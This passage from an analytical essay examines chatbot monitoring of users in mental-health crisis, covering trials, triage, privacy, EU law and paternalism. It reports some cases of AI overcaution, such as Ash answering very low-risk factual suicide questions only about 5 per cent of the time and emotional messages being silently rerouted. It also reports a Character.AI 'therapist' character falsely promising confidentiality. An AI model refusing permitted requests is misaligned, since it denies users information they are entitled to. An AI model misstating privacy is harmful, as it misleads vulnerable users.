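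Reviewers checked the app's side of the conversation by reading all 2,207 generated replies, and found no diagnoses, medical advice or offensive language. In the worst reply, the app told someone who had said only that they were hungover that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". Neither group had any serious adverse events, but few would be expected among 160 low-risk people over two weeks.

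Woebot Health retired its app on 30 June 2025 (HLTH, *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App*, 2025). The founder, Alison Darcy, told Aguilar (*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025) that the app closed because of the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration. Safety wasn't the stated reason. The agency also hadn't explained how developers should test products based on language models. The maker of a general chatbot can avoid that expense by not marketing it as treatment, even if people use it for the same purpose.

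Another founder closed his product because he thought it was unsafe. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns and Blurred Line* (2025) quotes Joe Braidwood, co-founder of Yara AI, who wrote that AI becomes dangerous, not just inadequate, when someone in crisis reaches out to it. This is one developer's judgement, but he had a financial interest in believing the opposite.

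### From a flag to a helpline

Asking users to confirm a crisis, as Wysa does, should remove many false alarms but could also remove real ones. The best evidence comes from the Koko trial, in which a short message about common worries increased the reported use of crisis services (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*). A classifier, with human moderators for uncertain cases, had flagged 1,580 people. When Koko asked them, 65.5 per cent agreed that they were in crisis. About half of the rest said Koko had misread their post, and the others said they had written about somebody else.

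Several hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had used a crisis service. Among those who answered, 41 per cent of the people who had called the flag a mistake said they had, as did 48 per cent of those who had said the crisis was somebody else's. Some of the second group may have sought help for a friend, but many of the denials were probably untrue. Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, adds in *Chatbot Safety* (2026) that most people who die by suicide deny any intent when clinicians ask. When a user denies being in crisis, a monitor should therefore lower its estimate of the risk, but not to zero.

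Of the Koko users who said they were unlikely to use a helpline, 53 per cent said this was because they just wanted to chat, 42 per cent because they didn't want anyone to call the police, and 14 per cent because they had no phone. In the group that got only the ordinary list of services, 14.4 per cent said they had used a text line and 4.6 per cent a suicide hotline. Offering a text line as well as a phone line might therefore reach more people than Wysa's 2.4 per cent suggests.

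The extra message raised reported use of a crisis service from 39.8 to 48.9 per cent. However, fewer than half of the participants answered the follow-up. If nobody who didn't answer used a service, the rates were 16.1 and 20.5 per cent, or one more person using a service for every 23 flagged.

A similar message failed in a later Dutch trial that recorded clicks instead of asking people what they had done. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) randomised 1,222 visitors to a suicide prevention website who had severe suicidal thoughts and little wish to contact its helpline. Some got a message tailored to their reason for hesitating, and others got general advice. Of those who finished, 33.1 per cent of the tailored group and 35.7 per cent of the general group clicked through to the helpline, a difference that chance could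 easily explain. The tailored group nevertheless said they were more likely to make contact later, which is a reason to distrust stated intentions.

Still, about a third of these reluctant people clicked "helpline" when the last page offered two buttons, "exit" and "helpline". Normally, fewer than a tenth of people who take the site's self-test go on to the helpline page. The layout of a referral may matter more than its wording, though the trial didn't test the buttons and its participants were volunteers. Insel wants services to go further and use "warm handoffs", in which the system connects a person to a crisis service or books an appointment for them.

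### Triage at Crisis Text Line

People who text Crisis Text Line, a US charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, have already asked for human help. The charity's software tries to identify the most urgent texters so that counsellors can answer them first. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health crisis chat messages*, a paper about a different service, notes that a first-come, first-served queue can leave an urgent message waiting behind less urgent ones. It adds that in 2020 the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline answered only about 30 per cent of chats and 56 per cent of texts.

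There seems to be no controlled study of how much time the ranking saves at Crisis Text Line, but a simple example shows what to expect. Suppose 100 people are waiting, ten of them at high risk, and a counsellor becomes free every minute. If counsellors take people in order of arrival, the average wait is about 50 minutes. Suppose instead that software with 80 per cent recall and a 10 per cent false-positive rate moves the people it flags to the front. It flags eight of the ten people at high risk and nine of the others, and these 17 wait about 9 minutes on average. The two people at high risk whom it misses wait about 59 minutes on average, longer than they would without the software.

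The average wait for people at high risk falls from 50 minutes to 19. Just under half of the flags are correct, but a false alarm here only moves someone up the queue. Everyone who stays in the queue reaches a counsellor, who can correct the software's mistake.

The counsellors then make their own assessment. According to *Text Psychometrics*, they ask in turn about suicidal thoughts, a plan, access to the means, and whether the texter intends to act within 48 hours. If the risk is high, a supervisor joins. The supervisor may contact the emergency services if the texter is in immediate danger and can't be calmed or agree on a safety plan.

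The paper also tests whether software can recognise the most dangerous conversations. Its test set contained 206 conversations that led to an emergency intervention and 2,152 in which the person had suicidal desires but no plan, means or time frame. The set left out people in between, such as someone with a plan but no date, who are the hardest to rank. An emergency intervention is also a supervisor's decision, so software that predicts it perfectly would reproduce the supervisors' errors. Faster answers and accurate ranking do not show that fewer texters died, though a shorter wait helps someone in crisis whatever happens later.

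### Ash's 20,000 conversations

*Beyond Simulations*, a January 2026 audit of Ash, is the most detailed recent report on a language-model therapy product in ordinary use. It covers 20,000 conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, with users who had agreed to let their data be used for research. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A separate language model searched the conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and psychologists reviewed the ones that this model had flagged and Ash's safety classifier had not.

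| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged by the language model | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as risks the classifier had missed | 45 | 35 |
| Of those, no crisis resources from Ash either | 3 | 0 |

The classifier found 85 per cent of the 536 known cases, if all 456 conversations it detected were real cases. Ash gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed. One user had earlier explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed it, but Ash interpreted it correctly and offered help. This supports the argument for a safer model, since a chatbot that had read the whole conversation caught what a separate check on the user's messages missed.

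All three remaining cases involved self-injury without suicidal thoughts, and the failures were mild. In one, the only sign of self-injury was the abbreviation "SH" in the last message. In another, Ash gave no helpline number, but the user wrote afterwards that talking to Ash had made the urge to cut themselves go away.

The researchers give a failure rate of 0.38 per cent, which is three out of the 800 conversations that the language model flagged. But psychologists found no risk in 264 of those, so the rate among the 536 known cases, 0.56 per cent, is more informative. Both rates are low, but the true rate could be higher because nobody looked for cases that the language model had missed. The December result isn't clear evidence of improvement. In September, a missed conversation went to the psychologists if the language model flagged it in at least one of four runs. In December it took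 three flags, so the psychologists had fewer chances to find a failure.

The audit counts a case as a success if the user received crisis resources, so it can't show whether anybody used them or was safer afterwards. Insel finds the results reassuring about safety but says there is little evidence that showing people a crisis line works.

Smaller reports from 2026 have similar gaps. In the pilot described in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8 per cent of participants triggered an alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and decided that none required contacting the participant. The reviews were quick, but the pilot leaves open whether the staff's help would have worked. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, four patients who had Wysa as part of a referral for mental health care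 triggered its escalation themselves, and the app flagged one more. The researchers found no adverse events in patients' notes, but the notes would contain only what patients or crisis services had reported.

### The missing trial

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned chatbot users to monitoring or no monitoring. The randomised trials above varied something else.

| Trial | What differed between the groups | Monitoring |
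|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Chatbot or waiting list | Staff read the chatbot group's conversations |
| Woebot | Generative or scripted replies | The same classifier for both groups |
| Koko | Extra message or the ordinary list of services | The same classifier for both groups |
| Dutch helpline | Tailored or general advice | The same questionnaire for both groups |

Nobody knows how much harm monitoring prevents, or whether it causes harm by making people less candid. The Therabot results don't show whether the staff contributed to the improvement in symptoms, or whether the chatbot would have done badly without their help.

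Part of the difficulty is that suicide is rare. For a trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual standard of significance, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

people, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates in the two groups. If 14 people in 100,000 would die by suicide in a year without monitoring, roughly the US rate, and monitoring prevented a fifth of those deaths, $n$ is about 2.5 million. Only the largest chatbot companies have enough users, and they would also need to find out who had died. A therapy app could study a more common outcome, such as self-harm or contact with a crisis service, with far fewer people.

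Testing suicide detection also raises an ethical problem, because few review boards would let a company switch it off for half its users. That objection is weaker for dependence and false belief, which most services don't yet monitor, so a trial there wouldn't remove a protection users already had. A company could introduce such a monitor for a random half of the users who agreed to take part, then compare the two groups' sleep, social contact and distress after six months.

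### What does not carry over to general chatbots

Therapy services choose whom they serve, or at least whom they study. The Therabot trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Chatbot for depression, anxiety and eating disorders*, excludes people under treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. These people are among those a general chatbot endangers most, and it has no screening interview to identify them. We therefore can't infer how such users would fare from the good safety records of Therabot and Woebot.

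A classifier's flags are also more trustworthy in a known population, so the same software could look much better in a therapy app than in a general assistant. About 2.7 per cent of Ash's conversations contained a known risk, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users. At Ash's base rate, 71 per cent of flags from the imaginary classifier with 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate would be correct, compared with only 12 per cent at ChatGPT's. The comparison is rough because one rate counts conversations and the other counts users.

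Ash can also be far more cautious than a general assistant. The researchers asked it factual questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. It answered directly about 5 per cent of the time, while three versions of GPT-5 always did. Answering so rarely might be acceptable in a therapy app, but it would make a general assistant useless to a student or journalist asking such questions.

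Clinical staff are the hardest feature for a general chatbot to copy. A chatbot with 800 million weekly users would receive as many messages every 20 seconds as Therabot's participants sent in the whole trial, even if each user sent only one message a week. Yet staff may make some therapy apps safer. For *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*, Common Sense Media researchers had more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps. The apps were often no safer than general chatbots, but those that involved licensed professionals did better. A company running a general chatbot could hire clinicians for the most serious cases, but it would depend on software to identify those cases.

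Users of therapy services have also agreed to some form of care. Therabot's participants had volunteered for treatment and could expect staff to contact them. Somebody who asks a general assistant for a recipe has not agreed to this, even if the company's terms mention safety checks. The assistant can still raise a concern by asking a question in the conversation, as Wysa does, because the user can answer it, ignore it or say that it is mistaken.

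## Privacy and surveillance

A dyadic monitor adds inferences about users to the data that a chatbot company holds. The company already has Martin's conversations, which he can reread. With the monitor, it also has an inference about him, such as "possible acute risk". He never wrote that he was suicidal, and he may never learn that a classifier flagged him as possibly suicidal.

The inference about a user is also easier to misuse than the conversation it came from. Somebody reading Martin's transcripts would have to connect the football, the late nights and the telescope to see that he might be in danger. A risk label needs no interpretation, so anyone who obtained the labels could sort millions of users by risk in seconds. At the 12 per cent precision of the earlier example, most of the users labelled "suicidal" would be false alarms.

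### Who could obtain the label

The table lists six groups that might obtain such a label. Most of the examples involve other kinds of sensitive data, because few companies have held labels like these for long.

| Who | How | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | They review flagged accounts | About a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly discussed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account |
| Hackers | They steal the database | In 2020, a hacker demanded money from patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish therapy company, after stealing their records |
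| Courts | They order a company to keep or hand over records | In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case |
| Police | They get a warrant, or the company volunteers the data in an emergency | In 2020, Denver police investigating a fatal fire got a warrant for accounts that had searched Google for the victims' address |
| Advertisers | The company shares data to target its adverts | In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission accused the therapy service BetterHelp of sharing users' health data with Facebook and others |
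| A buyer | It acquires the company's records | Character.AI's bankruptcy sale in 2026 |

The police in the Denver case had no suspect, so their warrant asked for data on everyone who had done a particular thing. A company that labels users as possibly violent already has such a list, and after an attack the police could ask for every flagged user in the town. Without labels, the company would have to create the list first, and it could object to the burden.

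US courts generally can't force a psychotherapist to reveal what a patient said in treatment. A user who tells a general chatbot the same things has no equivalent protection.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Sensitive data can also reach a new organisation through a series of decisions that each seemed reasonable. Crisis Text Line, the charity that ranks texters by urgency, shared anonymised data from its conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit company that sells customer-service software. *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), by the technology researcher and founding board member danah boyd, describes how this happened.

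The charity first stored conversations so that texters could resume them hours later. It then used them to train counsellors, decide whom to answer first, and support outside research. The board refused to sell the data to insurers and other groups that wanted it. But it let the charity's founder start Loris, kept a significant share in the company, and gave it access to scrubbed data on terms like those for researchers. Loris planned to teach crisis counsellors' skills to people at other organisations, and boyd hoped this would reduce the need for a crisis line. By 2021, Loris was advertising software that helped customer-service agents judge a customer's mood. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that Loris said the software drew on an analysis of nearly 200 million messages.

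The charity ended the arrangement on 31 January 2022, days after the news site Politico reported on it. Texters had technically agreed to it, because the charity sent its terms with its first automatic reply. But boyd had always assumed that nobody in crisis would read them, and she now says she was wrong to vote for the arrangement.

The charity's chief executive, Trujillo (2025), replies in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that the charity never made money from personally identifiable information and gained nothing financially from Loris. She adds that Loris accessed no data after early 2020 and had to return or delete what it had. Trujillo discloses that she used to work for an investor in Loris. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2022), a US advocacy group, objected to the commercial use itself, arguing that it violated the intimacy of crisis conversations however thoroughly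 the charity had anonymized them.

There is no public evidence that anyone identified a texter from the shared data, so the harm may have been mainly to people's trust. But removing identifying details doesn't stop a company from using messages a person sent in distress to improve a product she would never have agreed to help. Deleting the messages has limits too, because the company can keep the software it developed from them.

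### The Character.AI sale

Character.AI, the companion app, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the proposed sale covered private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included internal risk scores for users the company had flagged, so the company was offering its judgements about people for sale along with their conversations. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) mentions the scores but doesn't explain what they measured, so they may have rated rule-breaking rather than vulnerability.

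The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. Under the terms proposed in November, the buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could have resold the data. In that policy, the company had told users that it didn't sell personal information for money. The company argued that the same policy allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Both statements could be true, since companies often promise not to sell data but reserve the right to transfer it with the business, though few users would notice the difference.

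Some users may have heard an even stronger promise from the chatbot. Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that when consumer groups tested a "therapist" character, it told them, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me".

On 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm formed less than three weeks earlier, as the winning bidder for the platform, with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says user information is moving with the platform so that people can keep their accounts and chat histories, and that no accounts or data of users under 18 will transfer. The bankruptcy court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

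Many adult users will want to keep their accounts, and leaving out minors' accounts is an improvement. But the exclusion seems to depend on a user's current age. Someone who discussed self-harm with a chatbot at 16 and has since turned 18 would presumably have those chats transferred, although the attorneys general asked the court to protect chats that users wrote as minors. About 19 million other US accounts remain in the sale, and the announcement doesn't mention the risk scores.

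Calli Schroeder, a lawyer quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, slightly overstates the problem in calling bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the court has appointed an independent privacy ombudsman to review the sale. The states' objections may have helped to get the minors' accounts removed. Still, users had to rely on regulators to intervene within a few weeks.

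### Using a vulnerability score to increase engagement

A company could misuse a vulnerability score without selling it. Mehta and colleagues warn that methods like theirs could help someone profile vulnerable users, exploit their weakest moments or optimise engagement with harmful conversations.

Software designed to limit users' dependence would need little modification to encourage it. Picano and Niyato's planner estimates a user's stage of dependence and rules out replies that are too likely to deepen it. If a developer reversed that rule, the same estimate would help the planner find the replies most likely to keep the user attached. More crudely, the developer could leave the replies unchanged and send a "we miss you" notification to anyone with a high dependence score who hadn't opened the app that day.

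No public evidence shows that a chatbot company has used safety scores to increase engagement. A company that wanted to exploit lonely users wouldn't need the scores, because a system trained to maximise time in the app can learn who responds to affection without labelling anyone. Banning the use of safety scores for engagement would therefore remove an easier way to exploit these users, but not the incentive to do it. The ban would still be fairly easy to audit, since an inspector could check whether the systems that send notifications or choose adverts have access to the scores.

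### Whether people disclose less when they are watched

Privacy also affects how well monitoring works, because a classifier can only analyze what people are willing to write. For example, many of the Koko users who were unlikely to use a helpline didn't want anyone to call the police.

Some of the best evidence that people disclose less when they can be identified comes from the US Army. Warner and colleagues (2011) compared soldiers' answers in the army's routine health screening after a tour in Iraq with answers to an anonymous survey. Soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often in the anonymous survey. They had careers to protect, so the effect may well be smaller for ordinary chatbot users.

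Lucas and colleagues (2014) had people talk to an animated interviewer. Participants who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid of revealing things about themselves, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person controlled it. People may confide in chatbots partly because they think nobody is listening. If so, human review could discourage this more than an automatic banner would.

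Neither study tested a chatbot that monitors its users. OpenAI has publicly described scanning conversations and referring some threats to the police, yet by its own figures more than a million people a week tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans or intent. Users might not mind the monitoring, or most of them might not know about it. A company could find out by explaining its monitoring prominently to a random half of new users and comparing how often each half mentions distress. If the informed users mentioned it much less, a monitor's measured recall would be misleading, because it would leave out users who kept their distress to themselves.

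### What European law covers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data, including data about mental health, as a special category that companies may not process unless an exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the stricter rules also cover data that reveals sensitive information indirectly, so an inference can count as health data even if the user never disclosed a diagnosis. In 2023, the court added that the rules apply whether or not the information is correct. A suicide-risk label should therefore count as health data, even when wrongly attached to a novelist. It is less clear whether a dependence score counts, because attachment to a chatbot isn't an established diagnosis.

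The most obvious exception is explicit consent. Another lets a company process health data to protect someone's life, but only if that person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, which is rarely true of someone who is able to type. Some companies might instead be able to rely on a law that permits such processing in the public interest. GDPR also gives Martin the right to see the data a company holds about him and have errors corrected, but he is unlikely to ask about a label he doesn't know exists.

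The EU's AI Act restricts emotion recognition but does little about inferences from text. It bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban is limited to those two settings, so it doesn't apply to a person chatting at home. The ban also covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. The law firm CMS reports that the European Commission's guidelines list inferring emotions from written text as an example outside the ban.

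According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the guidelines include systems that infer emotions from keystrokes in the ban. Oddly, the ban would then allow an employer's chatbot to infer sadness from what an employee typed but not from how she typed it. Another article in the Future of Privacy Forum's series notes that practices outside the AI Act's bans may still be unlawful under GDPR, which applies whether the inference came from a face or a sentence.

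A separate ban in the AI Act is more relevant to engagement. It covers AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if the system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Commission's examples include unpredictable, personalised rewards that encourage compulsive use, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's guidelines count psychological harm as well as physical and financial harm. A company that used dependence scores to keep disabled users chatting could therefore break the law even if it read only text.

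Some people whom a dyadic monitor would flag as vulnerable don't fit those categories. The Dutch law firm Holla explains that disability here means a long-term impairment, so somebody with chronic schizophrenia would probably qualify. Martin, an employed adult with no diagnosis who has been unwell for three weeks, probably wouldn't. The Act's ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques isn't limited to particular groups, so it might protect him, but only if the company had used such techniques.

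### The reply that companies already have the chats

Supporters of monitoring can reply that these risks already exist, because chatbot companies store conversations and scan them for abuse. Anyone who bought or stole the conversations could recreate the labels with a commercially available model, as Moore and colleagues did for their donated chats. Removing the risk scores from Character.AI's database would do little to protect its users if the buyer kept their chats.

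The reply is weaker when a label outlasts the conversation or is shared without it. If Martin deletes a chat, the label derived from it may remain. A company could also give an advertiser a list of "high-risk" accounts without revealing any messages. In a custody dispute, "flagged for delusions on 14 occasions" might carry more weight than a transcript that a judge would have to interpret. But a company can use a classifier to trigger a helpline banner, or an assessment to shape a single response, without storing the result.

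Model-only monitoring carries some of the same privacy risk. If a company records that its chatbot endorsed a delusion in Martin's account on day 12, the record also implies something about Martin. The company can reduce this risk by removing his name, because it only needs to know how the chatbot failed. It can't remove his name from a dyadic monitor's records if it may have to call in help for him. According to the Stanford HAI article, Moore's team accepts that privacy concerns could be an obstacle to detection filters.

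### Ways to limit exposure

| Method | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Thieves and buyers who arrive after deletion | Misuse before deletion; a court order to keep the data |
| Purpose limits | Use by marketing or product teams | A company that breaks or rewrites its rules; a buyer they don't bind |
| Local processing | Theft, sale or seizure of labels held by the company | Anyone with access to the user's device |
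| Aggregate analysis | Staff reading individual conversations | Use of the original chats, which the company may still store |
| Yes-or-no labels without text | Exposure of the user's words | Exposure of the labels themselves |

Deleting labels sooner can make a leak much smaller. If a company flags 100,000 new users a month and keeps the labels for five years, a thief could take 6 million of them. If it deletes each label after 30 days, the thief could take about 100,000. A monitor for acute risk can delete its data quickly, but a monitor for dependence needs weeks or months of history. Dependence is the least urgent of the three conditions but requires the longest record, which is a good reason to measure it with an occasional questionnaire instead.

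Purpose limits are stronger when software enforces them. A company could keep labels in a separate database that only the safety system can open, and log every access. Crisis Text Line had rules and a board that debated them seriously, but the board approved each new use.

Local processing means running the classifier on the user's phone or computer, which is easy for a simple classifier such as the one behind DelusionScore. But large chatbots mostly run on company servers, so the conversation would still go there. The label would also have to leave the device before a reviewer or relative could act on it. For Amara, the invented teenager with an abusive father, a label on a phone that he checks could be more dangerous than one on a company server.

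Aggregate analysis looks for patterns across many conversations without identifying users. Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in 2024, has Claude summarise conversations without private details, groups similar summaries, and shows analysts only groups that are large enough to hide individuals. Such a tool could help a company decide what to fix in its model by showing that conversations about awakened chatbots were becoming more common, but it couldn't alert anyone that Martin was giving away his telescope.

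Mehta and colleagues show that some analysis doesn't need the text of conversations. They fitted their model of mutual influence to yes-or-no labels, and plan to release those labels without the messages, timestamps or original identifiers. They suggest that similar methods could reduce the exposure of raw text when companies evaluate or moderate conversations in aggregate. However, a person or a system still has to read each message to label it. If the labels stay attached to a named account, they are themselves sensitive inferences that need protecting. Deleting the text may also leave a wrongly labelled user worse off, because a novelist, for example, could no longer prove that an alarming sentence came from a draft chapter.

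## Paternalism and wrongful labelling

A risk label can wrong a user even if it never leaves the company. Suppose a classifier mistakes a novelist's draft for a sign of a breakdown, and her chatbot starts giving guarded answers and repeatedly asking whether she is safe. The company has then treated her, for her own good, as less able to run her own life than she is, which is roughly what philosophers mean by paternalism.

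### Soft and hard paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin counts an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the person interfering believes it will benefit the other person. The last condition excludes much of what chatbot companies do, such as withholding a bomb recipe to protect other people or ending a conversation for fear of a lawsuit.

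John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to coerce him. He allowed that a bystander may pull a man back from a collapsing bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, we may warn him but must let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious or in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents him from thinking clearly.

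In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg developed this exception into what we now call soft paternalism. It permits others to stop a person from harming himself only if his choice is substantially involuntary, for example because he is deluded or misinformed, or if they need to intervene briefly to find out whether it is voluntary. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism, which overrides a choice even when the person is informed and competent. He also thought that the graver and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary a choice must be before others should let it proceed. On this view, a company may do more when Martin gives away his telescope than when he skips football.

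### Three interventions

A helpline banner hardly counts as paternalism, because the user can ignore it, just as the man in Mill's example can ignore a warning that a bridge is unsafe. But repetition can make the banner oppressive. A widower who sees a crisis line whenever he mentions his wife's death may stop mentioning her.

Withholding information interferes more. When somebody who has just lost a job asks for a list of tall bridges, the case for soft paternalism is strong, since suicidal despair often passes and refusing would delay an innocent tourist by a few minutes. It is much weaker for Ruth, an invented retiree in Oregon with terminal cancer, who asks which drugs doctors prescribe under the state's assisted-dying law. A classifier that flags her intention to die would be correct, but her choice may be informed and settled, in which case refusing for her own good is hard paternalism.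 Oregon requires two doctors to examine a patient and confirm that she is capable of making this decision.

The hardest intervention to justify is steering an adult away from a chatbot relationship she values. There is usually no emergency, and she may know that the chatbot is software. The soft paternalist argument is that she doesn't see what is happening to her. Xu and colleagues argue that people rarely notice themselves becoming dependent, because things seem to be going well, and that a system should therefore intervene early and gently. They add that "surface consent" is no evidence of autonomy, because someone who has handed over her judgement may be entirely satisfied. This goes too far, because if a user's contentment is never evidence, she has no way to show that the system is wrong about her.

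OpenAI adopted a mild version of steering in October 2025, when it added a section to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The section discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even if the user sees the assistant as a companion (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). It mainly limits what the chatbot itself says, and doesn't require it to tell anyone to give up a relationship. Some adults who used GPT-4o, a model many had become attached to, still objected to guardrails in its successors that discouraged such relationships (Fortune, 2026). Fortune estimates that about 100,000 people still used GPT-4o daily shortly before OpenAI retired it in February 2026.

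Those users may have had something to lose. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3 per cent reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't establish that Replika was responsible, but the finding is a reason not to assume that ending such a relationship is safe.

### Judging capacity from text

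Soft paternalism depends on a judgement about capacity, which is the ability to make a particular decision. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult has capacity unless someone shows otherwise, and an unwise decision is not proof of incapacity. A person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision. The test applies to one decision at a time, so a person may be unable to decide about medication but able to decide whom to talk to in the evening.

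A clinician tests a patient's capacity to make a decision by explaining the choice and asking the patient to explain it back. A classifier that reads messages can't do this. It can detect that Martin thinks a chatbot is conscious, but not whether he can weigh the reasons for and against giving away a telescope. Mill's "excitement or absorption" describes both Martin at four in the morning and a mathematician close to a proof, so signs of it don't show that a user lacks this capacity.

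Even a correct diagnosis wouldn't show that a user lacks the capacity to make their own decisions. Gareth Owen and colleagues (2008) assessed people newly admitted to psychiatric hospitals in London and estimated that 60 per cent lacked the capacity to decide about their treatment. The other 40 per cent could decide, although they were ill enough to be in hospital. The proportion with capacity is presumably higher among people who are unwell but living at home and using a chatbot.

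In the earlier example, only about one flag in eight was correct, so most of the people such a system restricts wouldn't have the condition meant to justify the restriction, and even some of those who did would still have the capacity to make their own decisions.

Feinberg's allowance for brief intervention is a better basis for acting on a flag. A chatbot can ask whether the user is thinking of suicide or wants the bridges for a novel, which is only a minor intrusion. The answer isn't an assessment of capacity, and people sometimes lie. The allowance also covers only the time needed to find out, so it can't justify a label that keeps affecting replies after the user has given a convincing explanation.

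### The rerouting dispute

In the autumn of 2025, many ChatGPT users discovered that the service was switching models in the middle of their conversations. OpenAI had announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons for longer before it answers, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

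Two weeks later, Sam Altman set out a principle to "treat our adult users like adults". *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by lex-au, contrasts this principle with the revelation, in an investigation posted on X on 27 September, that ChatGPT was sending some messages to an unannounced model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". The Decoder reports that in lex-au's tests, harmless messages often triggered the switch if they were emotional or personal, as did questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness.

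Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* describes paying customers who couldn't turn the feature off and often couldn't tell when it had acted. One complained of "silent overrides" and a model menu that had become "UI theater". A post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, describes the same kind of switch during symbolic and artistic writing, after which the replies became more filtered. In that case the user saw a notice that GPT-5 had answered, though the menu still showed GPT-4o.

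Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on 28 September in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router for "sensitive and emotional topics". The router worked one message at a time and switched models only temporarily, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that some experts and users welcomed the safeguards, while others accused the company of treating adults like children. OpenAI had given itself 120 days to improve the system.

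A switch that lasts for one message is close to what Feinberg's soft paternalism permits, and GPT-4o was a poor model for somebody in crisis. The users' complaints about which topics triggered the switch and about not being told are stronger. "Acute distress" is a plausible sign of impaired choice, but "sensitive and emotional topics" include most of what people discuss with friends. And users can't object to a switch they don't know about. OpenAI could have labelled each rerouted reply with the model's name without announcing that it thought the user was distressed. The reports don't establish how often the router was wrong, because they rely on complaints and chosen test messages, and OpenAI published no error rate.

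On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, to handle distress as well as the reasoning model did, and began routing distressed conversations to it. In December it removed the router for free users and those on the cheapest plan. The Decoder points out that these users also lost distress routing. OpenAI justified this by citing the new default model's better safety scores, which is the model-only argument in practice, but cost and speed probably mattered too. The reasoning models were expensive, and a source told WIRED that their slow replies had reduced daily use.

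The current rule is only partly public. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, updated in November 2026, warns business and university customers that older models may still reroute requests for safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, which also covers ordinary accounts, says that anyone who explicitly chooses GPT-5.6 Sol will stay on GPT-5.6. It doesn't say whether sensitive messages are an exception, so subscribers can't tell from that page whether the 2025 practice still applies to them.

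### Who bears the errors

False flags most often affect people whose ordinary writing resembles that of someone in trouble. Mehta and colleagues warn that culturally grounded, religious, figurative, fictional and joking statements may be especially easy to misclassify.

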